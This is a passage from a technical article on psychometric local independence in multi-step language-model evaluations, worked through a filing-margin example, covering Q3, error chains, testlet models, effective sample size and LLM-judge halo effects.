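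P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ | θ) = P(X₁ = x₁ | θ) × … × P(Xₙ = xₙ | θ)

The pairwise or weak form requires only that, for every ability and every pair of items i and j:

P(Xᵢ = 1, Xⱼ = 1 | θ) = P(Xᵢ = 1 | θ) × P(Xⱼ = 1 | θ)

With seven steps, the pairwise form sets 21 conditions at each ability level, and the full form sets 120. Noventa and colleagues call the full form extremely restrictive. Many methods for finding violations check only pairs.

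Scores can pass every pairwise check and still violate the full form. Suppose a filing gives its figures in thousands, and a model independently misreads revenue and profit as millions, each half the time. If it misreads both, the factor of 1,000 cancels and the profit margin is still right. If it misreads only one, the margin is wrong. The margin is therefore right half the time whether or not the revenue is right, and the same is true for profit, so every pair of scores is independent. But the model can never get both figures right and the margin wrong, which would happen in 1/8 of runs if the full form held.

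This example works only because the chances are exactly one half. If the model got each unit right 90% of the time, the margin would be right in 90% of the runs with the right revenue and in 10% of the others, a dependence that a pairwise check would easily detect.

### Correlated scores and separate prompts

Both forms of local independence apply at a given ability, so they allow scores to correlate across models of different ability. Suppose half the models in a test have ability 2, half have ability −2, and two items have difficulty 0. The strong models pass each item 88% of the time and the weak ones 12%, so the pass rate for each item across all the models is 50%. If the two scores were unrelated across all the models, both items would be passed 25% of the time. Instead, both are passed 39.5% of the time, and the scores have a correlation of 0.58, even though they are independent at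 each level of ability.

Asking each question in a new session prevents an earlier answer from affecting a later one, but it does not guarantee local independence. The scores on two figures can still be linked if both come from the same blurred scan.

### Shared-source and response dependence

In 2008, Ida Marais and David Andrich distinguished two ways that local independence can fail. One is trait dependence, or shared-source dependence, in which items draw on the same document, topic or extra skill. The other is response dependence, in which the answer to one item changes the chance of passing another.

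Local independence can fail in both ways in the margin task. A badly scanned filing makes all four figures hard to read, so the revenue and profit scores may be linked through shared-source dependence, even though neither answer affects the other. If the model reads 520 as 420 and uses the wrong figure in the division, the margin is wrong too, which is response dependence. Asking for the margin in a new session, with the correct figures supplied, would break the link between revenue and margin, but asking for the figures in separate sessions would not break the link between revenue and profit.

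A bad scan doesn't always violate local independence. If the analyst treats "second-year revenue in this filing" as its own item, the item's difficulty already includes the effect of the blur. The scores can still be independent as long as the blur affects all models of the same ability equally. Local independence fails when models of equal ability handle the blur differently, or when the analyst uses one difficulty for both clean and blurred filings.

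Suppose two models have the same θ, but on blurred filings one reads each figure correctly 95% of the time and the other 65%. An analyst who knows only θ expects 80% from both. Under local independence, they would then misread both revenue and profit in 4% of runs. The actual rate, averaged over the two models, is 6.25%, because a misread revenue makes it more likely that the run came from the model that is worse at blurred scans, and therefore that the profit is wrong too.

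### A difficulty that shifts with the previous answer

Response dependence needs a different description, because the earlier answer itself changes the odds. Andrich and Kreiner (2010), in *Quantifying Response Dependence Between Two Dichotomous Items Using the Rasch Model*, measure it as a change in the difficulty of the later item. Passing the first item lowers the difficulty of the second by d, and failing it raises the difficulty by d:

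P(X₂ = 1 | X₁ = 1, θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b₂ + d)))

P(X₂ = 1 | X₁ = 0, θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b₂ − d)))

In the margin task, a model of ability 1 reads the second-year revenue, with difficulty −1, correctly 88.1% of the time. The margin has difficulty 0. These are its chances of getting the margin right for different values of d:

| d | After right revenue | After wrong revenue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
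| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 87.1% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 4.7% | 88.1% |

Andrich and Kreiner argue that d is easier to interpret than a correlation or the weight of an interaction term, because it is on the same scale as difficulty. In the earlier example, where difficulty was a sum of features, a blurred scan added 0.6. If d were 0.6, failing the first item would make the second harder by the same amount.

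One drawback is that the margin's overall pass rate, shown in the last column, rises from 73% to 88% even though its difficulty stays at 0. The rate rises because most runs get the revenue right and benefit from the shift. Balázs and De Boeck note in *Detecting local item dependence stemming from minor dimensions* that the difficulty parameter loses its natural interpretation in models of this type.

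The formula also describes a carried error badly. Under strict scoring, a model's chance of getting the margin right might be 83% after reading the revenue correctly and almost zero after misreading it. With a difficulty of 1.71 and a d of 2.29, the formula gives chances of 83% and 5% for a model of ability 1, which is close. But with the same numbers, the chance of a right margin after a wrong revenue rises to 27% for a model of ability 3 and 73% for one of ability 5. It should stay near zero at every ability, because dividing 52 by the misread revenue of 420 doesn't give the correct margin of 10.0%.

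### Order and combination dependence

In 1997, Machteld Hoskens and Paul De Boeck drew a different distinction, between order dependence and combination dependence. Order dependence is asymmetric and occurs in a sequence, such as when a calculation uses an earlier result. Items that share content or make sense only together have combination dependence, which is symmetric.

Both models give a weight to each of the four possible patterns of two scores and divide it by the sum of the weights. Combination dependence changes the weight of passing both items. Order dependence raises the weight of passing both and lowers the weight of passing only the first, or the reverse. Noventa and colleagues compare order dependence with the difficulty shift for an item of difficulty 0 followed by one of difficulty 4, both taken by respondents whose abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard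 deviation 1:

| Model | Both right | Only first right | Only second right | Neither right | First item passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local independence | 1.9% | 48.1% | 0.9% | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Difficulty shift, d = 1 | 4.7% | 45.3% | 0.3% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| Order dependence, strength 1 | 7.8% | 25.7% | 1.3% | 65.3% | 33.5% |

The difficulty shift leaves the first item's pass rate at 50%. Order dependence lowers it to 33.5% because it gives less weight to passing only the first item, which is the usual result when the second is so hard. In a report, the margin comes after the revenue and can't make the revenue harder to read. The difficulty shift therefore suits a chain of steps better, although the name "order dependence" suggests otherwise.

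With only two items, a tester can't tell from the scores whether the dependence is of the order or the combination type. Doubling the strength of the interaction and adjusting the difficulty of the first item turns one model into the other, so both describe exactly the same sets of results. The tester has to know from the task itself which step used the result of the other.

### Causes of dependence in a report

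The American psychometrician Wendy Yen published a much-cited list of causes of dependence in 1993. Some of them, such as fatigue, have no obvious counterpart in a language model. Four clearly apply to reports:

| Cause | Example in the margin task | Kind of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Common passage | All four figures come from the same blurred filing | Shared-source |
| Chained items | The margin uses the misread revenue | Response |
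| Explaining an earlier answer | The model has to justify its "no breach" | Response |
| Common grader | One LLM judge marks every explanation too generously | Shared-source |

Balázs and De Boeck reduce the causes of local dependence to two. They link order dependence to an item's place in a chain, and combination dependence to an overlap in the items' content or in the mental processes the items require.

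An explanation can fail even if the model is good at explaining. If the model has wrongly concluded that there is no breach, it can't give a correct reason for that conclusion. It may also repeat the misread revenue as evidence, so that it loses marks for the margin, the conclusion and the explanation because of one misreading.

Using the same judge for several steps creates links between the marks that have nothing to do with how the model works. A judge that marks down rounded figures may fail both margins in the same report. A judge that has just failed the revenue may mark the conclusion more harshly. One mark then affects the next, which is closer to response dependence. Running the model in separate sessions doesn't remove either effect, because both arise in the marking.

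Yen also lists time pressure, which has a partial counterpart in language models. *Modeling Sequential Dependencies in Progressive Matrices* (2024) points out that timed tests may count items a person never reached as failures, so someone who doesn't reach one item also fails all those after it. Similarly, a run that hits its output length limit before reaching the margins would lose the marks for both margins and the conclusion. The study also mentions learning during the test as a possible cause of dependence. A model could likewise benefit if working out the first-year margin gave it a pattern to copy for the second.

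A sequence of related items doesn't always produce strong dependence. *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* (2024) tested language learners on successive turns of a conversation and gave them feedback on their previous answers. After the analysis controlled for total score, only 3.6% of 7,681 item pairs had a correlation above 0.3, a common threshold. The feedback may have reduced dependence by letting learners who had misunderstood one turn correct themselves before the next. A model that wrongly writes 420 in a report usually gets no such feedback.

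### Patterns that cannot occur

Noventa and colleagues bring these notions into one framework. They call the list of possible patterns of right and wrong answers a structure, and they use processes to describe how likely each pattern is.

One example uses two sums, 2 + 3 and 1/2 + 1/3. If everyone who can add fractions can also add whole numbers, a person may have mastered neither sum, only the first, or both, but never only the second. A separate process for slips and lucky guesses explains why someone may still answer only the second correctly.

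A strictly scored margin depends on the revenue in much the same way. If the revenue is wrong, the margin can be right only if a second mistake cancels the first. For example, if the model reads the revenue of 520 as 420 and the profit of 52 as 42, it gets a margin of 42/420 = 10.0%, which matches the key.

The framework sorts the notions as follows:

| Notion | What links the two scores | Patterns it rules out |
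|---|---|---|
| Shared-source dependence | An ability or condition that the analysis leaves out | None |
| Difficulty shift | The first answer makes the second item easier or harder | None |
| Order or combination dependence | Extra weight for some patterns | None |
| Prerequisite | Passing the second item requires passing the first | Second right, first wrong |

Noventa and colleagues call the first three kinds of model probabilistic and the prerequisite model deterministic, although slips and guesses add chance to the prerequisite model too. In their example with difficulties of 0 and 4, the prerequisite model gives the same percentages as the difficulty shift if the second item has a difficulty of 3, a guess rate of 0.6% and a slip rate of 6%. The two models can therefore give the same results for one pair of items.

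The guess rate doesn't have to rise with ability, so the prerequisite model can describe a carried error without predicting that strong AI models will get the right margin from the wrong revenue. The prerequisite model works less well for the conclusion, because the chance that the verdict is still right after a misreading varies from filing to filing.

An analyst can also add the scores of dependent items together instead of describing the link between them. *Accounting for Local Dependence with the Rasch Model* shows how a model for the total absorbs the dependence into its thresholds, the parameters that separate one total from the next. *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures* points out that this loses diagnostic information, since a total of 1 normally doesn't show which of two items the respondent passed. No information is lost if one item is a strict prerequisite for the other. For example,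 if the margin can't be right unless the revenue is, a total of 1 means that the revenue was right and the margin wrong.

### How the scoring rule creates dependence

The margin has the revenue as a prerequisite partly because of how the grader marks it. Suppose a model does the margin task 1,000 times on the same filing and always reads the profit correctly. It reads the revenue correctly in 881 runs, and it divides correctly 83% of the time whether or not the revenue is right. A grader can mark the margins in these runs in two ways:

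| Revenue | Margin | Strict score | Follow-through score |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 731 | 731 |
| right | wrong | 150 | 150 |
| wrong | right | 0 | 99 |
| wrong | wrong | 119 | 20 |

With follow-through scores, 83% of the margins are right after a right revenue and 83% are right after a wrong one, so the revenue score doesn't predict the margin score. With strict scores, the same 1,000 runs make a right revenue look like an almost perfect prerequisite for a right margin. Strict scoring creates this dependence by comparing every margin with the answer key's 52/520, including the 119 margins that the model could only have calculated from a wrong revenue.

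Follow-through scoring removes this mechanical part, but a misreading can also change what the model does next. If the model detects that 420 million contradicts the growth stated in the filing, it may go back and check, or it may treat other, correct figures as unreliable.

Some evidence suggests that a model's performance on a step depends on the step's context. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that language models often make logical errors in a proof that they identify as errors when given the same inference alone. A tester therefore can't assume that a model divides equally well in every context. The finding doesn't show that an earlier mistake makes the next step worse, because the proof differs from the isolated inference in other ways.

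The difficulty shift is a good measure of what remains. Suppose the model divides correctly in 83% of runs after a correct revenue figure but in only 70% after a wrong one. The natural logarithms of the odds are 1.59 and 0.85, and d is half the difference, or 0.37. The formula assumes that ability can overcome the shift, which is reasonable here because a better model could still divide 52 by 420 correctly.

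The four extraction steps get the same scores under strict and follow-through scoring, so follow-through scoring doesn't change the dependence between them that comes from a shared source, such as a bad scan.

### Would more abilities restore independence?

A common reply is that dependence only shows that the analysis has too few abilities. *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures* mentions the argument that dependence acts as a dimension, another scale on which respondents differ. Noventa and colleagues cite a traditional definition of a test's dimensionality as the smallest number of abilities that makes its items locally independent. By that definition, any dependence means that the analysis needs more abilities.

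This advice is good for a shared source. The two models that read 95% and 65% of blurred figures correctly have the same θ, but they differ in a lasting skill. If the analyst adds an ability for reading blurred scans, the remaining dependence between revenue and profit disappears. The analyst can estimate this ability from one set of blurred filings and use it to predict how each model will do on the next.

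A carried error is different, as the 1,000 runs show. One model produced them all from one filing, so its abilities are the same in every run, however many abilities the analyst includes. Strict scoring marks the revenue wrong in 119 runs and the margin wrong in 269. Under local independence, both would be wrong in about 32 runs, but both are wrong in 119. Differences in ability can't explain the other 87. The analyst could add a variable for "misread the revenue in this run", but it would only repeat the revenue score.

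An analysis of many different models may hide this problem, because chained items can look like evidence of a second ability. Spray and Ackerman (1987), in *The Effect of Item Response Dependency on Trait or Ability Dimensionality*, simulated 1,000 people with a single ability who took a test of 50 items. Some of the items formed chains, in which the result on one item affected the result on the next. They then ran a principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of the items that account for most of the variation in the scores. When all the items were of similar difficulty, the components had these sizes:

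| Strength of the chain | Largest component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 0.97 |
| Mild | 17.2–17.3 | 1.03–1.11 |
| Medium | 17.2–17.3 | 1.61–1.75 |
| Strong | 17.5–18.2 | 3.17–3.80 |

In one of the strong cases, anyone who failed an item in the chain also failed the next one, much as happens when an error carries forward. The second component had a size of 3.17 and consisted mainly of the eight items in the chain. An analyst could easily mistake it for a second skill, although the simulation contained only one. Spray and Ackerman considered mild chains more realistic for ordinary tests. With mild chains, the scores looked almost one-dimensional, so counting components can also miss a chain.

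Fit to the data may not show which failure occurred either. Noventa and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Edward Ip that models with several abilities can be empirically indistinguishable from models with one ability and dependent items. They also warn that using an extra ability to represent strong order dependence can inflate the estimated parameters, so analysts have reason to distrust very large values.

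The two explanations predict different results when a tester supplies the correct revenue in the runs where the model misread it. Most of the wrong margins should stay wrong if the model lacks some second ability, but about 83% should become right if the carried error caused them.

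## Detecting dependence and counting its cost

Supplying the correct revenue shows whether a carried error caused the wrong margins, but every case needs a new run. A tester can first look for dependence in the scores they already have.

### Yen's Q3

The most common check is Q3, which Wendy Yen published in 1984. It measures how strongly two items still go together after the analysis has accounted for ability. The analyst first fits an IRT model. Subtracting a respondent's predicted chance of passing an item from the actual score, 1 or 0, leaves a residual. The analyst then correlates the residuals of each pair of items across all respondents:

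dᵢ = Xᵢ − P(Xᵢ = 1 | estimated θ)

Q3 for items i and j = correlation of dᵢ and dⱼ

In the earlier example, respondents of ability 1 had an 88.1% chance of reading the revenue correctly and a 73.1% chance of getting the margin right. The last two columns show how often each result occurs under local independence and when a misread revenue always makes the margin wrong.

| Revenue | Margin | Revenue residual | Margin residual | Product | Independent | Always spoiled |
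|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.032 | 64.4% | 73.1% |
| right | wrong | 0.119 | −0.731 | −0.087 | 23.7% | 15.0% |
| wrong | right | −0.881 | 0.269 | −0.237 | 8.7% | 0% |
| wrong | wrong | −0.881 | −0.731 | 0.644 | 3.2% | 11.9% |

Under local independence, the products of the two residuals average 0. When the misreading always makes the margin wrong, they average 0.087. Dividing 0.087 by the product of the residuals' standard deviations, 0.324 and 0.443, gives a correlation of 0.61.

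Real values of Q3 are lower because the analyst has to estimate ability from the same scores. The usual Rasch estimate is the ability at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number, so each respondent's residuals add up to zero, and a positive residual on one item must be offset by negative ones on others. Even independent items therefore have slightly negative residual correlations, about −1/(n − 1) for n similar items, or −0.17 for the seven steps of the margin task. The estimate also hides part of the dependence in a chain, because a misreading that causes three failures lowers the estimated ability, which makes those failures look less surprising.

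This makes it hard to say how high Q3 must be to indicate dependence. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) found published cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.7, with little evidence for any of them. It recommends simulating a reference instead. The analyst uses the estimated abilities and difficulties to generate many artificial data sets that satisfy local independence, calculates Q3 in each, and checks whether the real value is unusually high compared with the simulated ones.

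Their example uses teachers' ratings of 566 Danish schoolchildren on nine signs of hyperactivity. "Blurts out answers" and "difficulty awaiting turn" had a Q3 of 0.34, and "leaves seat" and "runs about or climbs excessively" had a Q3 of 0.26. A cutoff of 0.3 would flag only the first pair, and a cutoff of 0.7 would flag neither. In 10,000 simulated data sets without dependence, the largest of the 36 correlations exceeded 0.24 only 1% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain either pair's correlation.

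A much smaller correlation is enough to suggest dependence if the analyst chose the pair before looking at the data. For a single pair, the simulated correlation exceeded 0.05 to 0.07 only 5% of the time. This helps with reports, because a tester can tell from the task which steps use each other's results and name those pairs in advance, such as revenue and margin, instead of searching through every pair.

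But Q3 needs many respondents. Christensen and colleagues simulated between 200 and 1,000, while Arkoudas and Batzoglou had 24 language models. With 24 respondents, the correlation between two unrelated residuals is more than 0.2 away from zero about a third of the time. A high Q3 value also doesn't show which step affected the other, or whether both depended on the same bad scan.

### Evidence from rubric criteria

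The best current evidence on written answers comes from *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* by Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026). They train language models with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for a good answer, and use IRT to combine the verdicts into a single reward. Their formula assumes local independence, so they test it on four collections of prompts, including medical and scientific questions.

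They used 48 runs per prompt, and an LLM judge marked each criterion in a separate request. For each prompt, they fitted a model with one quality scale for the runs and a difficulty and a discrimination for each criterion. To calculate Q3 for a pair of criteria, they estimated each run's quality from the other criteria only, so that the pair could not influence the estimate. They then ran the same analysis on simulated data sets that satisfied local independence.

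The single quality scale explained 72.8% to 85.3% of the dependence between pairs, depending on the collection. They measured dependence as mutual information, which is how much one verdict reduces uncertainty about another. The remaining positive links were concentrated in criteria with similar wording:

| Pairs of criteria | Flagged as too strongly linked | Expected under local independence |
|---|---|---|
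| Least similar wording | 3.1–4.2% | 2.7–4.2% |
| Most similar wording | 13.7–23.5% | 10.3–12.2% |

Negative links were also common. Counting positive and negative links together, 12% to 17% of all pairs crossed a threshold that only 5% should cross under local independence, and at least half of these had a negative correlation. In the negative pairs, a run that met one criterion was less likely to meet the other than its quality would predict. A trade-off could cause this, for example if one criterion requires detail and the other requires brevity.

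These results are encouraging for rubrics, but they don't resolve the question for chained steps. The quality scale describes a single run, not a lasting ability, so its estimate can reflect carried errors. If a misread revenue figure makes the margin and the conclusion wrong, the run gets a low quality estimate, which then seems to explain all three failures. Leaving revenue and margin out of the estimate doesn't prevent this, because the estimate still includes the conclusion, which failed for the same reason. Some of the explained 72.8% to 85.3% could therefore be due to carried errors.

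Similar wording is also a poor way to detect a chain. "States revenue of 520 million" and "concludes that the firm is in breach" can form a chain but share almost no words, so they would fall in the group where Yazdani and colleagues found almost no excess. Their analysis doesn't separate criteria that use each other's results from criteria that only appear in the same rubric.

### Repeating one task with one model

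A tester can give a language model the same item 1,000 times by starting a new session for each run. A psychometrician can't do this with a person, who would remember the question. When the model and the filing are fixed, ability and difficulty don't vary between runs, so a two-by-two table of the results on two steps shows whether they are linked.

Suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 runs on one filing, with follow-through scores for the margin, the model divides correctly less often after misreading the revenue.

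| | Margin right | Margin wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue right | 731 | 150 | 881 | 83% |
| Revenue wrong | 83 | 36 | 119 | 70% |
| Total | 814 | 186 | 1,000 | 81% |

If the two scores were independent, we would expect both to be wrong in 119 × 186/1,000 = 22 runs, but both are wrong in 36. The chi-squared test adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The result is 12.1, which chance alone would exceed about once in 2,000 such experiments. The odds ratio measures the strength of the link and is 1 for independent scores. Here it is (731 × 36)/(150 × 83) = 2.1. Half its natural logarithm is 0.37, the difficulty shift d from the previous section.

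The test depends on how many runs contain a misreading, since only those show what happens after one. With 100 runs in the same proportions, there would be about 12 misreadings and a chi-squared value of only 1.2, which could easily be due to chance. If the model never misreads the revenue, the table gives no evidence about the link, however many runs there are. Such uniform results are common; in Yazdani and colleagues' groups of eight runs, 52% to 81% of criteria had the same verdict in every run.

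Testers may be tempted to add up tables from several filings to get more misreadings. This can create a link where none exists. Suppose a model independently misreads revenue and profit 5% of the time each on a clean filing and 35% of the time each on a blurred one. With 2,000 runs on each filing:

| Filing | Both right | Only revenue right | Only profit right | Both wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
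| Clean | 1,805 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Blurred | 845 | 455 | 455 | 245 | 1.0 |
| Added together | 2,650 | 550 | 550 | 250 | 2.2 |

The combined table has about the same odds ratio as the table for revenue and margin, although neither filing has any link at all. The Mantel–Haenszel method avoids this by comparing the steps within each filing before it combines the results. If a, b, c and d are the four counts from left to right and n is their sum, the combined odds ratio is:

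Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n)

For these two filings it is exactly 1. Christensen and colleagues list tests of this type among the alternatives to Q3.

Runs still vary when the model and the filing are fixed, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. An early choice can affect several steps. A model may open the scanned image of a filing in one run and a text version in another, and it may use a calculator in some runs and do the division itself in others. If the runs that start with the image also happen to be those without a calculator, they will contain more misreadings and more wrong divisions, although the misreadings don't cause the wrong divisions. A tester can record these choices and make a separate table for each route. They should also do all the runs within a short period, in case the company changes the model.

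### Why a testlet model fits a chain badly

A testlet is a group of items tied to one source, such as several questions about one reading passage. Psychometricians often handle the dependence within a testlet by adding a term to the IRT model. Li, Li and Wang (2010), in *Application of a General Polytomous Testlet Model to the Reading Section*, use a model that takes this form for right-or-wrong items:

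P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ + a₂γ − t)))

Here θ is the respondent's general ability and t is the item's difficulty. The new term γ (gamma) has a separate value for each combination of respondent and testlet. It is positive if the respondent does better on this passage than their general ability suggests, perhaps because they know the subject. The weights a₁ and a₂ show how much the item depends on θ and γ, so if a₂ is 0, the testlet has no effect on the item.

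For example, let θ = 1, a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.8 and t = 0. With γ = 1, the chance of passing is 86%, and with γ = −1 it is 55%. The same γ applies to every item in the testlet, so a respondent who does unexpectedly badly on one item is likely to do badly on the others. A shared γ is a reasonable way to describe the effect of a blurred filing that some models handle better than others of the same ability.

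A chain has a different pattern. Suppose a model's misreadings of the two years' revenue are independent. Under strict scoring, each year's revenue is then linked to that year's margin, but the two years are not linked. A single γ can reproduce both links only if all four items have a weight on it, which also links the two revenues. The analyst could treat each year as its own testlet, but the conclusion uses both margins and would have to belong to both testlets, while the testlet model allows each item only one.

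The term is also symmetric, so it treats a wrong revenue figure and a wrong margin as two results of the same weakness, even if one caused the other. An engineer who relied on the testlet model might therefore try to improve the AI's general handling of the filing when correcting the revenue figure would have been enough.

### The cost of ignoring dependence

A tester has to allow for dependence when stating how precise a result is, even if the cause of the dependence is unclear. Suppose a model writes 250 reports with four scored steps each and passes 73% of the steps. If the 1,000 scores were independent, the standard error would be √(0.73 × 0.27/1,000) = 1.4 percentage points.

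Now suppose the scores within a report have an average correlation of 0.4. Linked scores partly repeat each other, so they contain less information. With m scores per report and a correlation of ρ (rho), the equivalent number of independent scores is:

1,000 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 1,000 / (1 + 3 × 0.4) = 455

This number is the effective sample size. The standard error is √2.2 times as large, or 2.1 points, so the 95% interval around 73% widens from about ±2.8 points to ±4.1.

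This can change a decision. Suppose a second model passes 78% of the steps on another 250 reports. If we treat all scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.0 points, and the 5-point gap between the models looks convincing. The correct standard error is about 2.9 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Splitting the reports into more steps hardly helps. The fine version of the margin task has 23 steps, so 250 reports would yield 5,750 scores. If the correlation stayed at 0.4, these would carry only as much information as 587 independent scores, and adding more steps could never raise that number above 250/0.4 = 625. With four steps per report, the tester would need 550 reports to match the information in 1,000 independent scores.

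The tester can get the right standard error without estimating the correlation, by calculating the share of steps passed in each report, taking the standard deviation of these 250 shares, and dividing it by √250. In the example, this also gives 2.1 points. This method works for both kinds of dependence, and for chains in which some steps are more strongly linked than others, as long as the reports are independent of each other.

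Psychometricians have found the same problem in tests for people. Li and colleagues simulated tests with three passages, 14 items per passage and 2,000 test-takers. Even when the passage effect was strong, a standard model that ignored the passages estimated difficulties that correlated 0.998 on average with the true ones. Ignoring the passages had a larger effect on test information and reliability, both in the simulations and in real English-test data. Analysts are therefore unlikely to notice when dependence makes the stated precision wrong, because the difficulties still look fine.

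Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between respondents. Suppose items from different passages have a correlation of 0.2 and items from the same passage have 0.3. Cronbach's alpha, the standard formula for reliability, gives 0.93 if the analyst treats all 42 items as separate and 0.80 if the analyst uses one total per passage. The 0.80 is the right figure for predicting performance on new passages, since the extra correlation within a passage doesn't carry over to them. The measurement error is then about 65% larger than it would be with a reliability of 0.93.

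Li (2009), in *An Information Correction Method for Testlet-Based Test Analysis*, proposes correcting the standard errors of ability estimates with a ratio like the 2.2 in the example. In simulations, the correction raised understated errors to an appropriate level across different testlet lengths and strengths of dependence. Li also warns that adaptive tests, which choose each item based on previous answers and stop when the estimate is precise enough, end too early if the analysis overstates precision. A tester who keeps running a language model until the error looks small enough would stop too early for the same reason.

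### The grader as a source of dependence

The halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression affects the marks for separate qualities, could also explain the two-by-two table for revenue and margin. Suppose the model divides just as well when it has misread the revenue, and calculates the margin correctly in 99 of the 119 runs with a wrong revenue. If an LLM judge wrongly fails 16 of those 99 margins because the wrong revenue gave it a bad impression of the report, the table will still show 83 right and 36 wrong.

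Judges also differ in severity, which an analyst needs to remove before measuring halo. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which adds the rater to the model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, give this version for ratings with several levels:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Pₖ is the chance of a rating of k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the chance of the rating just below it. In their case, θ is how hateful a social media comment is, δ is the difficulty of the question about it, α is the severity of the rater, and τₖ (tau) is the threshold for reaching level k. A step scored right or wrong has only one threshold, so the model becomes the Rasch curve with the rater's severity subtracted. If a step would pass 73% of the time with an average rater, it would pass 50% of the time with a rater one unit more severe and 88% with a rater one unit more lenient.

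Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer ten questions about each comment. The models differed from human raters in severity and in how the order of the questions affected their ratings. If a judge marks all steps of a report in one pass, such order effects may make a mark depend on which step came before it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of statistical model for ratings of summaries, fitted separately to human and LLM judges. Its severity term accounts for a judge that is strict with every summary, but not for one that is strict only with summaries that made a bad first impression.

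Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured both effects with 12 LLM judges and 977 Brazilian school essays. Each essay received a mark for each of five competencies, for a total of up to 1,000 points. The most lenient judge's average total was 219 points higher than the most severe judge's. Every judge's marks had a correlation with human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, so a tester who looked only at correlations would have missed this difference.

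To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet Rasch model and averaged the correlations between the residuals of the five marks, which is Q3 applied to a grader. The average ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. In a follow-up test with six cheaper judges, marking each competency in a separate call reduced the median from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. If four step scores per report had these median correlations, 1,000 scores would carry as much information as 518 independent ones when each report is marked in a single call, and 676 when each step is marked in a separate call.

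The follow-up was exploratory. The effect on step scores could also be smaller, because marking essays leaves more room for impressions than comparing work with an answer key. The remaining 0.16 is not necessarily halo, because some competencies may really be correlated. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that LLM judges have more halo than trained people. The same human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed alone and 0.36 to 0.59 together with the judges. As with Q3, there is no universal cutoff, so a tester should compare two ways of grading the same reports.

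Changing the judge can also link scores. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average total fell by 133 points. If a tester graded half the reports with each version, all the steps in one half would get stricter marks, and the steps would look dependent. Regrading 20 essays with the old and new versions detected four of the study's five version changes at least 86% of the time.

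Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the two ways of marking on 1,021 texts with 5,003 verdicts in all. Three LLM judges either read the whole rubric at once or took one criterion at a time. In 27 comparisons of accuracy with human labels, only two differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and both favored reading the whole rubric. But many individual verdicts changed:

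| Judge | Changed between the two ways of marking | Changed when the whole-rubric marking was repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% |

The repeats covered about a tenth of the texts. On those texts, changing the way of marking altered more verdicts than repeating it did, by 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points. Part of this difference could come from changes to the judges, since the two sets of runs were eight days apart. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't measure halo in this comparison, so we don't know whether reading the whole rubric made verdicts on the same text more alike. Equal accuracy doesn't rule this out, because a judge can make the same number of mistakes but concentrate them in fewer texts.

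Marking one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. A tester who wants to analyse the links between steps can therefore remove one possible cause of those links at a modest extra cost.

Adding a second judge is less useful than it seems, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers without writing any text. When Jev was confidently wrong on criteria with several levels, the three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the margin itself, a tester can avoid the problem by having a program score follow-through, because the program gives the same mark whatever else is wrong with the report.

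## How errors pass from step to step in language models

When a program does the marking, any remaining link between step scores comes from the language model or the filing. An error in one step can affect the next in three ways. Suppose a model has misread the revenue of 520 million as 420 million:

| Effect | What the model does next | Strict score for the margin | Follow-through score |
|---|---|---|---|
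| Carried value | Divides 52 by 420 and reports 12.4% | 0 | 1 |
| Changed behaviour | Makes a mistake in the division that it would not have made after a correct reading | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery | Notices that 420 contradicts the growth stated in the filing, rereads the scan and reports 10.0% | 1 | 1 if it also corrects the revenue, otherwise 0 |

Accuracy can fall over a long task because of the first two effects, because the third is absent, or because later steps are inherently harder. Each cause needs a different fix, so an engineer can't tell what to change from the drop in accuracy alone.

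### The law of compounding errors

If a model gets each of a task's n steps right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per step, a model makes no errors in 70% of runs of the seven-step margin task and in 8% of runs of a 50-step task.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

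H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With 99% accuracy on each step, a model can complete 69 steps in a row half the time, and with 99.9% accuracy it can complete 693. Improvements that look small on a test of single steps can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

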